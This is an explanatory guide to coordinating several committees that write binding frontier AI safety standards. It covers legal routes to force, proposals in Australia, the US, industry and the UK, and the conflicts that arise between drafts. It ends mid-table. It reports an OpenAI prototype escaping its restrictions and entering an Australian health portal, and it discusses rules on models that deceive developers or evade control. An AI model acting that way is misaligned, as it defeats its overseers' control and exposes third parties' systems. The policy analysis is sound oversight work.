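# How to coordinate several committees writing binding AI safety standards for one regulator

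## What binding AI standards are and who would write them

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, process or service in enough detail that different people can apply them and get the same answer. Standards cover, for example, the thread of a screw and how laboratories crash-test child car seats. A standards committee is a group of experts and interested parties that drafts one or more standards, working on the wording until it reaches consensus. Consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and it need not be unanimous. Most standards are voluntary at first, and firms follow them because their customers or insurers expect it. A binding standard is one that the law requires firms to meet.

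Several governments are considering binding standards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws often define by the amount of computing used to train them. Testing these models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents require different experts. A regulator (the public authority that gives the standards legal force or enforces them, and answers for the result) may therefore want a separate committee for each task, and must then make their standards work together. No jurisdiction appears to use exactly this arrangement for AI. The evidence on how to run it comes from European AI standardisation, current proposals, and older regimes in electricity, nuclear safety, food, aviation and vehicles. In those older regimes, the technology mostly changes more slowly and regulators have a longer record of failures to learn from.

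### Evaluation, security and incident standards

An evaluation standard sets rules for when and how developers test a model for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and how they report the results. It has to list the capabilities and specify when testing must happen and who counts as an independent tester. It also has to define capability levels, the steps on a scale of dangerous capability that trigger duties when a model reaches them.

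Some raw material for such a list already exists in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The harm must reach more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition leaves out information that the public can already find in similar form elsewhere, so a tester would need a baseline: what could the same person have done with a search engine? The bill itself would only oblige a large developer to publish how it uses a third party to assess these risks. An evaluation standard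 would fix the method, and one of its requirements might read:

> Before a developer first uses a new frontier model inside the company, an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer shall test the model for every capability in Annex A, with and without its safeguards, and shall state in writing which capability level the model has reached.

A security standard contains rules on protecting model weights, test environments and related systems from theft, tampering and escape. The weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output; anyone who copies them has, in effect, copied the model. The bill's wording on the subject is short. A developer's published framework must cover cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". An engineer could not build to that phrase,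 and an inspector could not check it. A standard would have to come down to something like this:

> No single person shall be able to move the complete weights of a level 3 model out of the environment in which the developer stores them. Two authorised employees shall approve each transfer, and the developer shall keep a record of it for five years.

The security committee does not decide what level 3 is. Its requirement depends on a result that someone else produces under the evaluation standard. This is a hand-off, a point where one standard relies on a term, result or decision from another. Most of the difficulty in running several committees comes from hand-offs.

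An incident standard contains rules on which events a developer must report, to whom, how fast and with what follow-up. The bill offers four kinds of "critical safety incident": unauthorised access to model weights (or their modification or theft), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of the model, and a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation whose purpose is to elicit it. So whether a developer must report a deceptive episode depends on what counts as that sort of evaluation, which is another hand-off. A sample requirement:

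> A developer that has reason to believe its model has entered a computer system without the owner's permission shall telephone the owner and the regulator's duty officer within 24 hours and send each of them a written account of the cause within 15 days.

The levels and deadlines in the three samples are illustrations that no legislature has adopted, but the detail about telephones responds to a real incident. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model, still in training, got round its restrictions and entered a part of an Australian government health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, and then it wrote to a generic e-mail inbox that staff check once a day, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The model did not reach sensitive personal data, as Mayger (2026) reported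 for Bloomberg in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. Still, the incident falls within the remit of all three committees. Someone should have checked before the training run whether the model was able and inclined to break into systems, someone should have kept it from reaching a live government system during training, and OpenAI should have had a deadline and a telephone number for reporting the breach.

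### Four routes to legal force

A committee's text, however good, becomes binding only when it gets legal force from outside the committee. This usually happens in one of four ways. They differ most in who can change the text afterwards, which matters a good deal because AI changes every few months.

A statute or rule can incorporate a committee's standard, which makes the text of the standard part of the law. The law normally names one dated edition. When an American federal agency incorporates a published standard, for example, it adopts only that edition, which stays in force until the agency amends its rule, even if the committee publishes a better one. The legislature or agency therefore keeps control of the law, but the law can lag behind the committee's standard for years. A law can avoid this lag by referring to whichever edition is current, but this lets the committee change the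 law by itself, which people who worry about private lawmaking object to.

Compliance with the standard can instead create a presumption of compliance with the law. The statute sets general goals, and a firm that follows the standard is presumed to meet them. A firm may use another method, but must then show that it meets the goals. The European Union does this with harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and which create the presumption once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal. The standards bodies can revise a standard at any time, but the revision carries no presumption until the Commission cites it. The Commission can refuse or withdraw a citation, but it cannot rewrite the standard. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a looser arrangement, which developers can use to help demonstrate compliance.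 Strictly, a standard that works by presumption is not binding, because firms may depart from it, but in practice few want the burden of proof.

Alternatively, a regulator can approve and then enforce a standard that somebody else has drafted. American electricity reliability standards are the best-known case. There the drafters propose the text, and the regulator can accept it or remand it, which means returning it with reasons, but cannot rewrite it. This process is slow, but it helps a regulator with several committees because every draft passes through one office before it binds anyone. That office can hold a security draft until the evaluation draft it depends on is ready.

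Finally, the regulator can issue the standard as its own rule. It may ask committees for advice, but it owns the text and can change it through the procedure set by law. In the United States, that procedure is usually notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers them in the final rule. This route makes control simplest but requires the most in-house expertise, because officials who cannot judge a committee's advice will end up copying it.

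### The proposals in December 2026

Legislators, companies and governments have put forward several schemes, and they take different routes.

| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who enforces them | Do they bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian AI Standards | The government writes the legislation; the author of the technical detail is unsettled | A new regulator, working with the Australian AI Safety Institute | Yes, if parliament passes the law |
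| FRONTIER Act (United States) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce sets minimum requirements; developers and licensed verifiers fill in much of the rest | The Attorney General and participating state Attorneys General; the Secretary of Commerce in emergencies | Yes, if Congress passes the bill |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | An industry-wide body with US government backing | Open | Depends on the powers the government gives it |
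| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up | No government body | No |
| UK Commons committee's bill | Ministers set the limits of acceptable risk; the author of the technical detail is unsettled | A new statutory regulator | Yes, if Parliament passes such a bill |

#### Australia

Australia's plan began before the Medicare incident became public. *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 statement by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised "a set of Australian Standards for AI". Despite their name, these standards are a legislative framework that, according to Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future*, covers energy, copyright, the workforce, education and national security. Technical standards written by committees would be one layer beneath that framework.

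On 10 November the government added safety and security to the framework. It would legislate mandatory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and would propose a new regulator to enforce them with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's reading of the announcement, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

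- keep security controls in place through every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the Australian Government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

Security, evaluation and incident notification each have their own line in the plan, so that work would divide quite naturally among three committees. Risk management and published frameworks draw on all three subjects, so a regulator that split the work would have to decide which committee is responsible for them.

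The government has yet to specify most of what a committee would need to know. Piper Alderman notes that it has not said whether it will define a frontier AI company by training compute, model capability, revenue or something else. It also has not said what independent evaluation involves, what counts as a serious risk or a notifiable incident, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be, or whether they will apply to directors. There is no commencement date. The magazine Information Age expects further details by the end of 2026 and a bill in parliament in 2027.

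It is also unsettled who would write the standards under the statute. In July, Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them. Mondaq described a lesser role for the office, coordinating their design in consultation with industry and trading partners. In November, Albanese said that the government was writing the bills and that they would include the regulator. None of these reports mentions a standards committee. But the duty to respond to updated standards implies that somebody will keep updating them, and an office that can draft one bill is not obviously the right body to revise test methods every year. For now, the most likely reading seems to be that the government would draft the standards with outside advice.

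Two reviews have since added some detail. Federal agencies carried out a rapid review of the Medicare incident and made 18 recommendations, all of which the government has accepted. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause. Another is to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

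The other review came from parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report has 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), published on 2 December, summarises them. The committee wants clear deadlines for incident reports. It also wants evaluators to work inside laboratories, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the evaluator requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. By contrast, officials said in November, according to Information Age, that the Australian institute would carry out the assessments. An evaluation committee could not write much until ministers chose between these two arrangements, because a test that a resident evaluator runs every week differs from one that an institute runs before release.

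The committee also proposed limiting how regulators can use incident reports. When the law requires companies to report possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not penalise them on the basis of that information, though they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. The argument for this limit is that firms report earlier when their reports can't be used to penalise them. A negligent firm might try to avoid penalties by reporting everything, but the power to investigate independently is meant to prevent that. The government's November announcement did not mention the idea, although the rapid review had recommended exploring something similar.

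#### The FRONTIER Act

On paper, the American bill has the regulator write the rules itself. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish, and would review those requirements at least once a year. The same deadline applies to rules for licensing private verifiers and to criteria for when a change to a model requires a new assessment. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, and a "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

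Developers and private verifiers would do much of the standard-writing. Each developer would choose its own risk thresholds and describe them in its framework. Each very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan with the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element adequate. Licensed verifiers could therefore use different tests on similar models. The bill limits this variation by having the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments. It also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise on granting and revoking licences. These panels are the nearest thing in the bill to standards committees,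 but they would not draft a common test.

The overall test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test has no numerical threshold, so someone would have to set one or apply the test without one.

The bill is more definite about enforcement. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Attorney General and any state Attorneys General who opt in could seek up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding, and breaching an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency,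 independent verification and incident reporting, so they could not pass new laws to fill gaps in the federal rules in those areas. This provision is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The July text numbers its definitions in section 2 but cites them by letter in section 3, so a reader looking for "subsection (t)" has to work out that it means definition 20. This is a small flaw in a single bill of modest length, but three committees may find it even harder to keep their cross-references consistent.

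#### The industry's own bodies

In July, Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, posted his proposal for a US-backed standards body that could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he compared it to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA's rules are binding because federal law requires most brokers to join, and because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. A FINRA for AI with both of those features would follow the third legal route above, in which an industry body drafts the rules and a public regulator approves them.

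The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives FINRA as the model and notes that the companies had at first wanted federal oversight.

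The authority would write practical benchmarks for its founders' public safety promises and help developers test models before release. Whether it would also run its own assessments was undecided in September. The companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about leading it. The authority could write good technical text, perhaps faster than a government could. ETV Bharat reports industry worries that the US government's own testing centre is short of expertise and money. But the authority could bind only firms that agree to be bound, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Its benchmarks would bind Meta only if a legislature or regulator adopted them by one of the four routes.

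#### The UK Commons committee

In November 2026 the House of Commons business committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It separates three jobs that the other schemes tend to combine. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, because they answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing and research centre, would supply technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the result, with powers to require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training, block a deployment or suspend a service.

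This recommendation binds no one, and it leaves a gap between the minister's decision and the regulator's inspection. A minister can decide that no model should give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Someone still has to define "serious help" and decide how many testers should try, for how long, and what score counts as failure. Those choices can make the limit much stricter or looser without any minister noticing. The committee listed ten weaknesses in the present system, starting with the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm and risk thresholds. It heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

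## How separately written standards come to contradict one another

Two committees can write contradictory standards without disagreeing about anything. One may borrow a definition from a document the other hasn't read, or set a deadline without knowing how long the other's test takes. Each standard makes sense on its own, but they conflict when a firm has to follow both.

### Six faults

Suppose three committees have drafted the evaluation, security and incident standards for frontier models, and an official at the regulator reads them together. She should look for six faults.

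Two standards may define the same word differently. Suppose the evaluation draft uses "deployment" to mean release to the public, while the security draft uses it to mean any use of the model, including use by the developer's own staff. A model used only inside the company then counts as deployed under the security standard but not under the evaluation standard, so the developer can put off the pre-deployment test for as long as the model stays internal. People will notice the conflict only when they compare the two definitions or, years later, when a firm and an inspector each quote a standard correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

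Two committees may set different thresholds for the same danger. For example, the evaluation committee might put a model at level 3 if it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The security committee, wanting a trigger it can apply before any test, might require protection for the weights of every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A more efficient model trained with fewer operations could complete 70% of the tasks and reach level 3, yet no rule would protect its weights. Lawmakers have already set different compute thresholds. California, New York and Illinois all use 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Mondaq's summary of the Illinois law, while the EU uses 10<sup>25</sup>, so a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> falls under only the European rules.

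Deadlines conflict when a developer cannot meet one without breaking another. If one standard requires a report within 24 hours and another within 72, a developer that reports within 24 satisfies both. But suppose the incident standard requires a written account of the cause within 15 days, and the security standard requires the developer to leave the affected systems untouched for 30 days while investigators copy them. The developer may then be unable to find the cause in time. Committees seldom notice such a conflict in the drafts unless somebody works through an imaginary incident day by day.

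Duplicate duties are easier to spot, because the same verb appears in two drafts. For example, the security standard requires the developer to report stolen model weights to one office, and the incident standard requires a report to another office on a different form. At first this only wastes time. Later one committee amends its form and the other does not, and the regulator receives differing accounts of the same theft.

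A gap, where each committee thought the other had covered a topic, is the hardest fault to find because there is no sentence to object to. For example, the evaluation committee assumes that keeping a model inside its test environment is a security matter, while the security committee, focused on protecting model weights, assumes that test environments are the evaluation committee's responsibility. A phrase such as "as specified elsewhere" with no clause number after it is a warning sign. Without such a sign, people tend to discover the gap after an accident.

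Finally, references can be circular. Suppose one standard bases a model's capability level partly on its record of reported incidents, and another requires developers to report incidents only for models at level 2 or above. A new model has no record and therefore no level, so nobody has to report its incidents and it never acquires a record. Two standards can cite each other harmlessly if they do so for different things. The official can find the harmful cases by drawing an arrow from each decision to the decisions it depends on and checking for loops.

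In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns of a similar problem in emergency planning, where organisations that optimise their response plans in isolation may duplicate effort, create incompatible protocols or leave critical gaps. Mengesha draws this argument from other high-risk fields, applies it to plans rather than standards, and does not count how often these faults occur.

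### The conflict over "risk"

A conflict over the word "risk" has already shaped Europe's AI standards. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees on handling safety in the standards they write, published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it by the probability and severity of harm.

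These definitions can give opposite answers. For example, a company's AI system for screening job applicants might wrongly reject two in every hundred qualified people over 50. A manager trained on ISO 31000 asks how this affects the company's objectives. If the rejected applicants are unlikely to sue and the system saves a lot of staff time, she may record a low risk, or even an opportunity, because effects can be good or bad under that definition. An engineer trained on Guide 51 asks how likely an applicant is to suffer harm and how serious it would be. He leaves out the company's savings and records a high risk, though both have applied their definitions correctly.

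The EU's AI Act uses the second definition. The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a slide presentation for people following the standards work, notes that this definition matches other EU product law and Guide 51, and contrasts it with definitions based on uncertainty. It also lists risk as a term on which two international AI standards differ from the Act. One is ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, which builds on ISO 31000.

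*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a paper from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, confirms that international standards work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A company could therefore follow the international guidance faithfully and never examine the harm the Act is meant to prevent.

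European drafters would still have had plenty to write even if everyone had agreed on the definition of "risk". ISO/IEC 23894 contains guidance, and a document that only makes recommendations cannot create a presumption of compliance. The Joint Research Centre also wanted standards that cover the product, not just how the company runs itself.

Europe adopted the international standard but didn't rely on it for the AI Act. The British edition, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (BSI, 2024), records that CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, adopted it as a European standard in February 2024. A proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, called for a separate standard that would compare the international texts with the Act's article on risk management and fill the gaps. JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee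 on AI, then declined to develop that standard with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

Work on the separate standard began in April 2024, according to the German standards body's project page, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft, CEN's *AI Risk Management*, went out for formal comment in May 2026, with publication planned for March 2027. It uses the Guide 51 definition of risk and explicitly excludes managing risks that organisations themselves face. The conflict over the definition meant that Europe could not save time by borrowing an existing standard, but it doesn't account for all three years of work. The Joint Research Centre reports that committees had trouble agreeing on the scope of new projects generally.

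Committees for frontier AI could easily use the word "risk" in different senses. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares international risk standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The companies' frameworks set capability thresholds but often don't define "risk" or explain how a test result translates into likelihood and severity. An evaluation committee that started from those frameworks could have no definition of risk. A security committee would probably start from the ISO/IEC 27000 family on information security, whose vocabulary follows ISO 31000. Both committees could write "reduce the risk to an acceptable level" and mean different things.

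Ziosi and colleagues observe that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address incident reporting, though some of the companies' frameworks do. If committees divided these international standards among themselves, no committee would find explicit guidance on incident reporting in its share.

### One incident under four sets of rules

Developers must look to lawmakers for rules on incident reporting, and those rules differ. The table compares the EU's Code of Practice with three American state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The Code's deadlines come from a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, and the Illinois entries come from Mondaq.

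| Rules | What a developer must report | First report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents. The AI Act's list covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, including loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
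| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Unauthorised access to model weights or their modification, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that subverts the developer's control and raises catastrophic risk | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

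Suppose a frontier model breaks out of its test environment and disables a hospital's computers. Surgeons postpone operations, and a patient dies. By the time the developer's engineers discover the cause, at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the hospital is running again and nobody else is in danger. The developer must report to Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and to New York by about the same time. California's deadline is the Tuesday 15 days after the discovery. The Code's deadline falls between Wednesday and that same Tuesday. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

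The deadlines differ but are compatible, because a developer can meet them all by writing to every authority by Wednesday. Mondaq similarly advises companies to build one incident process around the strictest deadline. The starting points need more care. If an engineer strongly suspects the model on Monday and confirms it on Friday, the Illinois deadline may run from Monday and the Californian one from Friday.

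Differing definitions of a reportable incident cause more trouble than differing deadlines. The model in the example could instead have read patients' files and left without hurting anyone. OpenAI's prototype might have done roughly that in Australia had it reached sensitive data. Illinois and California count loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the developer would probably have nothing to report there unless the model had also deceived it in the way their laws describe. The same is probably true in New York. In Europe, however, reading the files may breach data-protection duties that protect a fundamental right, which could make the intrusion a serious incident that the developer must report.

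These differences arose because different lawmakers wrote the four texts and none of them had the job of making the texts agree. The comparison shows what the faults look like and how firms cope with them, but not how often they would occur under one regulator.

### Three drafts for one regulator

The European standards for high-risk AI systems are a closer example of several groups writing for one regulator. The Commission requested the standards, one joint committee writes them, and the Commission then assesses them. The Joint Research Centre had warned that this work would require "close coordination and constant communication" between working groups.

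Three of the drafts show how hard that is. CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft on quality management, went out for comment in October 2025. The risk draft followed in May 2026, together with CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft on logging (the automatic recording of events in an AI system). One working group of JTC 21 wrote the quality and risk drafts, and another wrote the logging draft.

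The quality draft defines "performance" twice. One entry defines it as a measurable result, which can belong to a process or an organisation, and another as an AI system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. A duty to improve performance could therefore apply to the organisation or to the AI system. The cross-reference in the entry on continual improvement should show which meaning applies, but it points to the definition of "systematic" instead.

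"Harm" is a more serious case. Suppose an AI system drives a forklift into warehouse shelves and destroys them while nobody is there. Under the quality draft this is harm, because the definition covers damage to property, but under the risk draft it is harm only if the damage can lead to injury or interfere with someone's fundamental rights. Both drafts define risk in nearly the same words, by the probability and severity of harm, so they also differ on what counts as risk. The quality draft cites an earlier version of the risk draft as the source of its definition of harm, so the drafters probably copied a definition that later changed.

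The risk draft also copies the AI Act's list of serious incidents, which includes serious harm to property, but then refers the reader to its own narrower definition of harm. Read literally, that definition leaves the item on property with very little to cover. An incident committee that borrowed the list without noticing this would repeat the problem.

The risk and logging drafts each list the other as a normative reference, a document whose content becomes part of the standard's own requirements. Neither reference is dated, so each refers to the latest edition. Once the standards are published, a revision by one working group could change what the other group's standard requires without the other group doing anything. The risk standard is planned for March 2027 and the logging standard for May 2027. If both keep to schedule, the risk standard will rely for two months on a document that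 is not yet final.

A gap may also be forming in the coverage of human oversight. The risk draft refers to a companion standard called "Logging, transparency and human oversight", but that standard is now titled just "Logging" and its scope has narrowed to match, so a reader who follows the reference will find nothing on human oversight. Another standard may well take over the subject, but the risk draft does not list one. Similarly, the quality draft cites Annex F of the risk draft on fundamental rights, but the May 2026 version of the risk draft has no Annex F and covers those rights in Annex C.

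Some duties also overlap. The quality draft has a clause on monitoring a system after it goes on the market, the risk draft has one on collecting and reviewing information at the same stage, and the logging draft lists events to record for this monitoring. These clauses may be compatible, but a company will have to work out whether one procedure satisfies all three.

Most of these are slips that a careful editor would catch, and committees send out drafts so that readers can catch the rest. The quality standard has since gone through that process, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission's request also leaves out the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so the drafts show how committees work but not what frontier standards should contain. The drafters shared a parent committee, a secretariat and a statute that already defined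 many of their terms. Three independent committees for frontier AI would start with less in common, so their drafts would probably have at least as many faults.

### When similar words are deliberate

An official who checks for inconsistencies will sometimes find one that the drafters intended. The FRONTIER Act, for example, uses both "substantial modification" and "material modification", although in ordinary English both adjectives here mean roughly "big enough to matter".

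A substantial modification is a change to a model, and it obliges the developer to publish a new transparency report. A material modification is a change to the developer's safety framework, and the developer must justify it publicly. If a developer gives an existing model the ability to browse the web and run code, it may have substantially modified the model without changing the framework. A developer that raises the level of danger at which its framework requires extra safeguards has materially modified the framework without changing any model.

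The bill's two adjectives therefore mark a distinction, not a drafting fault. If two terms apply to different things and carry different duties, the drafters probably meant to separate them. Had the bill used both adjectives for changes to models and required the same report after each, one of them would have been a mistake or would have misled readers.

The wording is still unfortunate, because American courts often presume that when a legislature uses two different words, it means two different things. A lawyer could reasonably argue that "substantial" sets a higher bar than "material", or the reverse. The bill leaves the criteria for both to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who can prevent this by defining them together. Separate committees could do that only if each knew what the other was writing.

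"Substantial modification" also means something different in Europe. The AI Act's definition, which the logging draft repeats, covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance, or a change to the system's intended purpose. A large update that the provider planned and assessed in advance may not count. Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer "substantially" modifies a model, but the law does not define the word, according to Mondaq. A developer that sells the same model in all these places could have to ask three times whether a single update was substantial.

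## Dividing the work among committees

Before dividing the work among committees, a regulator should ask what it would gain, because every division creates hand-offs that somebody has to manage. A regulator with one committee would also have far fewer contradictions to deal with.

### Whether to divide at all

A single committee has one chair and one glossary. When the members drafting the security clauses need to know what "deployment" means in the evaluation clauses, they can ask the people across the table. The finished text is likely to be coherent because the same people have read all of it.

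Few people can judge every part of an AI safety standard. Biologists can work out whether a model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but they can't say how to protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service. Separate committees let experts concentrate on what they know and work at the same time. They can also greatly reduce the amount of discussion needed. A committee of 60 people contains 1,770 pairs of members who might need to talk, while three committees of 20 contain only 570 in total. But some of the 1,200 pairs split between committees would have noticed that two drafts conflict.

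Europe has taken a middle course by having working groups under a single joint committee, JTC 21, draft its AI standards. The European Commission requested standards in ten areas, from risk management to cybersecurity. Some definitions in the drafts don't match, which shows that a shared parent committee doesn't guarantee consistency, but it does mean that one body can correct the mismatches.

A regulator could also let competing verifiers choose much of the testing method, as the FRONTIER Act would. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this approach and campaigns for it, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so a statute shouldn't fix one testing method. Fathom would hold every verifier to one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any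 whose work failed in practice. The regulator could also learn by comparing their results. If one verifier retrains a model to remove its refusals and finds that the model can plan a cyberattack, while another only asks the model questions and finds nothing, the regulator has good evidence about which method to require.

Variety may also limit the damage from a bad test. Suppose a uniform standard gives a model two hours for each hacking task, but some models would succeed if given two days. All of those models would pass the safety test, at every company. If three verifiers used different time limits, at least some of the models would get a longer test.

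This objection to uniform standards is weaker than it looks. If each developer hires one verifier, no single model benefits from the variety, and a developer has an obvious reason to hire the verifier with the two-hour limit. Revoking licences may not help much, because catastrophes are rare and a verifier could use a poor method for years before anything exposed it. With a common test, the regulator can correct an error for every developer at once, but this helps only if it looks for errors and amends the test quickly.

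The regulator can get some of both benefits by requiring one common test for every model and a second test by a method the verifier chooses. If each test misses one dangerous model in ten, for unrelated reasons, the two together miss one in a hundred. If they miss models for the same reason, the second test adds little. Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* recommends a similar mixture for AI standards in general, with some convergence, so that several sources of pressure push companies the same way, and some divergence, so that nobody has to choose between a bare minimum and continuous improvement.

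Dividing the work among committees doesn't prevent a mistake in a standard from affecting everyone who follows it, because each committee still writes a single standard for its subject. The regulator can therefore decide separately whether to have several committees and whether to allow competing methods. Frontier AI standards require such different kinds of expertise that separate drafting groups seem hard to avoid, but the groups don't need to be independent of one another.

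### Four ways to divide the work

| Division | Example committees | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By subject | Evaluation; security; incident reporting | Each committee can recruit from one profession | A single event can concern all of them |
| By type of danger | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | The same specialists follow a danger from test to safeguard | Several committees write rules for the same weights |
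| By stage of a model's life | Training; release; later use | The standards follow the order of a developer's work | Several committees write rules for the same test |
| Common base with specialised standards on top | A base committee, then one for each subject | Shared matters have one author | Specialised committees must wait for the base |

Dividing the work by type of danger works well for tests, because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological virus has little in common with testing whether it can hack. It works badly for security, because a model has only one set of weights, and the same protections have to cover both biological and cyber dangers. If the biology committee requires two people to approve each transfer of the weights and the cyber committee requires three, the developer will need three, which makes the biology committee's rule redundant.

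The stages of a model's development overlap. Companies use models internally before release and often continue training them afterwards. The OpenAI prototype that entered the Australian health portal was still in training, so a committee responsible for incidents after release would not have covered the incident.

A common base avoids some of this duplication. For machinery, a general international standard sets out basic terms and a method for assessing risk, and standards for particular machines build on it. But a common base causes delays, because a committee can't finish a rule about level 3 models until the base defines level 3. A small base is quicker to write and leaves less to argue about.

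A regulator could also combine these divisions. For frontier AI, it could put a few shared matters in a base standard, divide the rest by subject, and let the evaluation committee set up a subgroup for each danger. This would probably suit the available experts better than any single division.

### Counting the dependencies

Each of *n* committees can depend on any of the *n* − 1 others, so dependence can run in at most *n*(*n* − 1) directions. That is 6 directions for three committees and 20 for five. The security committee's need for something from the evaluation committee counts separately from the reverse, because either can exist without the other. Some directions will have no hand-offs and others will have several.

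To find the dependencies between subjects, the regulator should list the subjects before it creates any committees. It can then make a table with the same subjects down the side and across the top, and write in each cell what the subject on the left needs from the subject above. The example below has five subjects, which gives 20 cells to consider, excluding those that pair a subject with itself.

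| | Tests | Capability levels | Test environments | Weight protection | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | – | Which abilities matter | Which tools a contained model may use | | |
| **Capability levels** | What testers can measure | – | | | Evidence that a model's level is too low |
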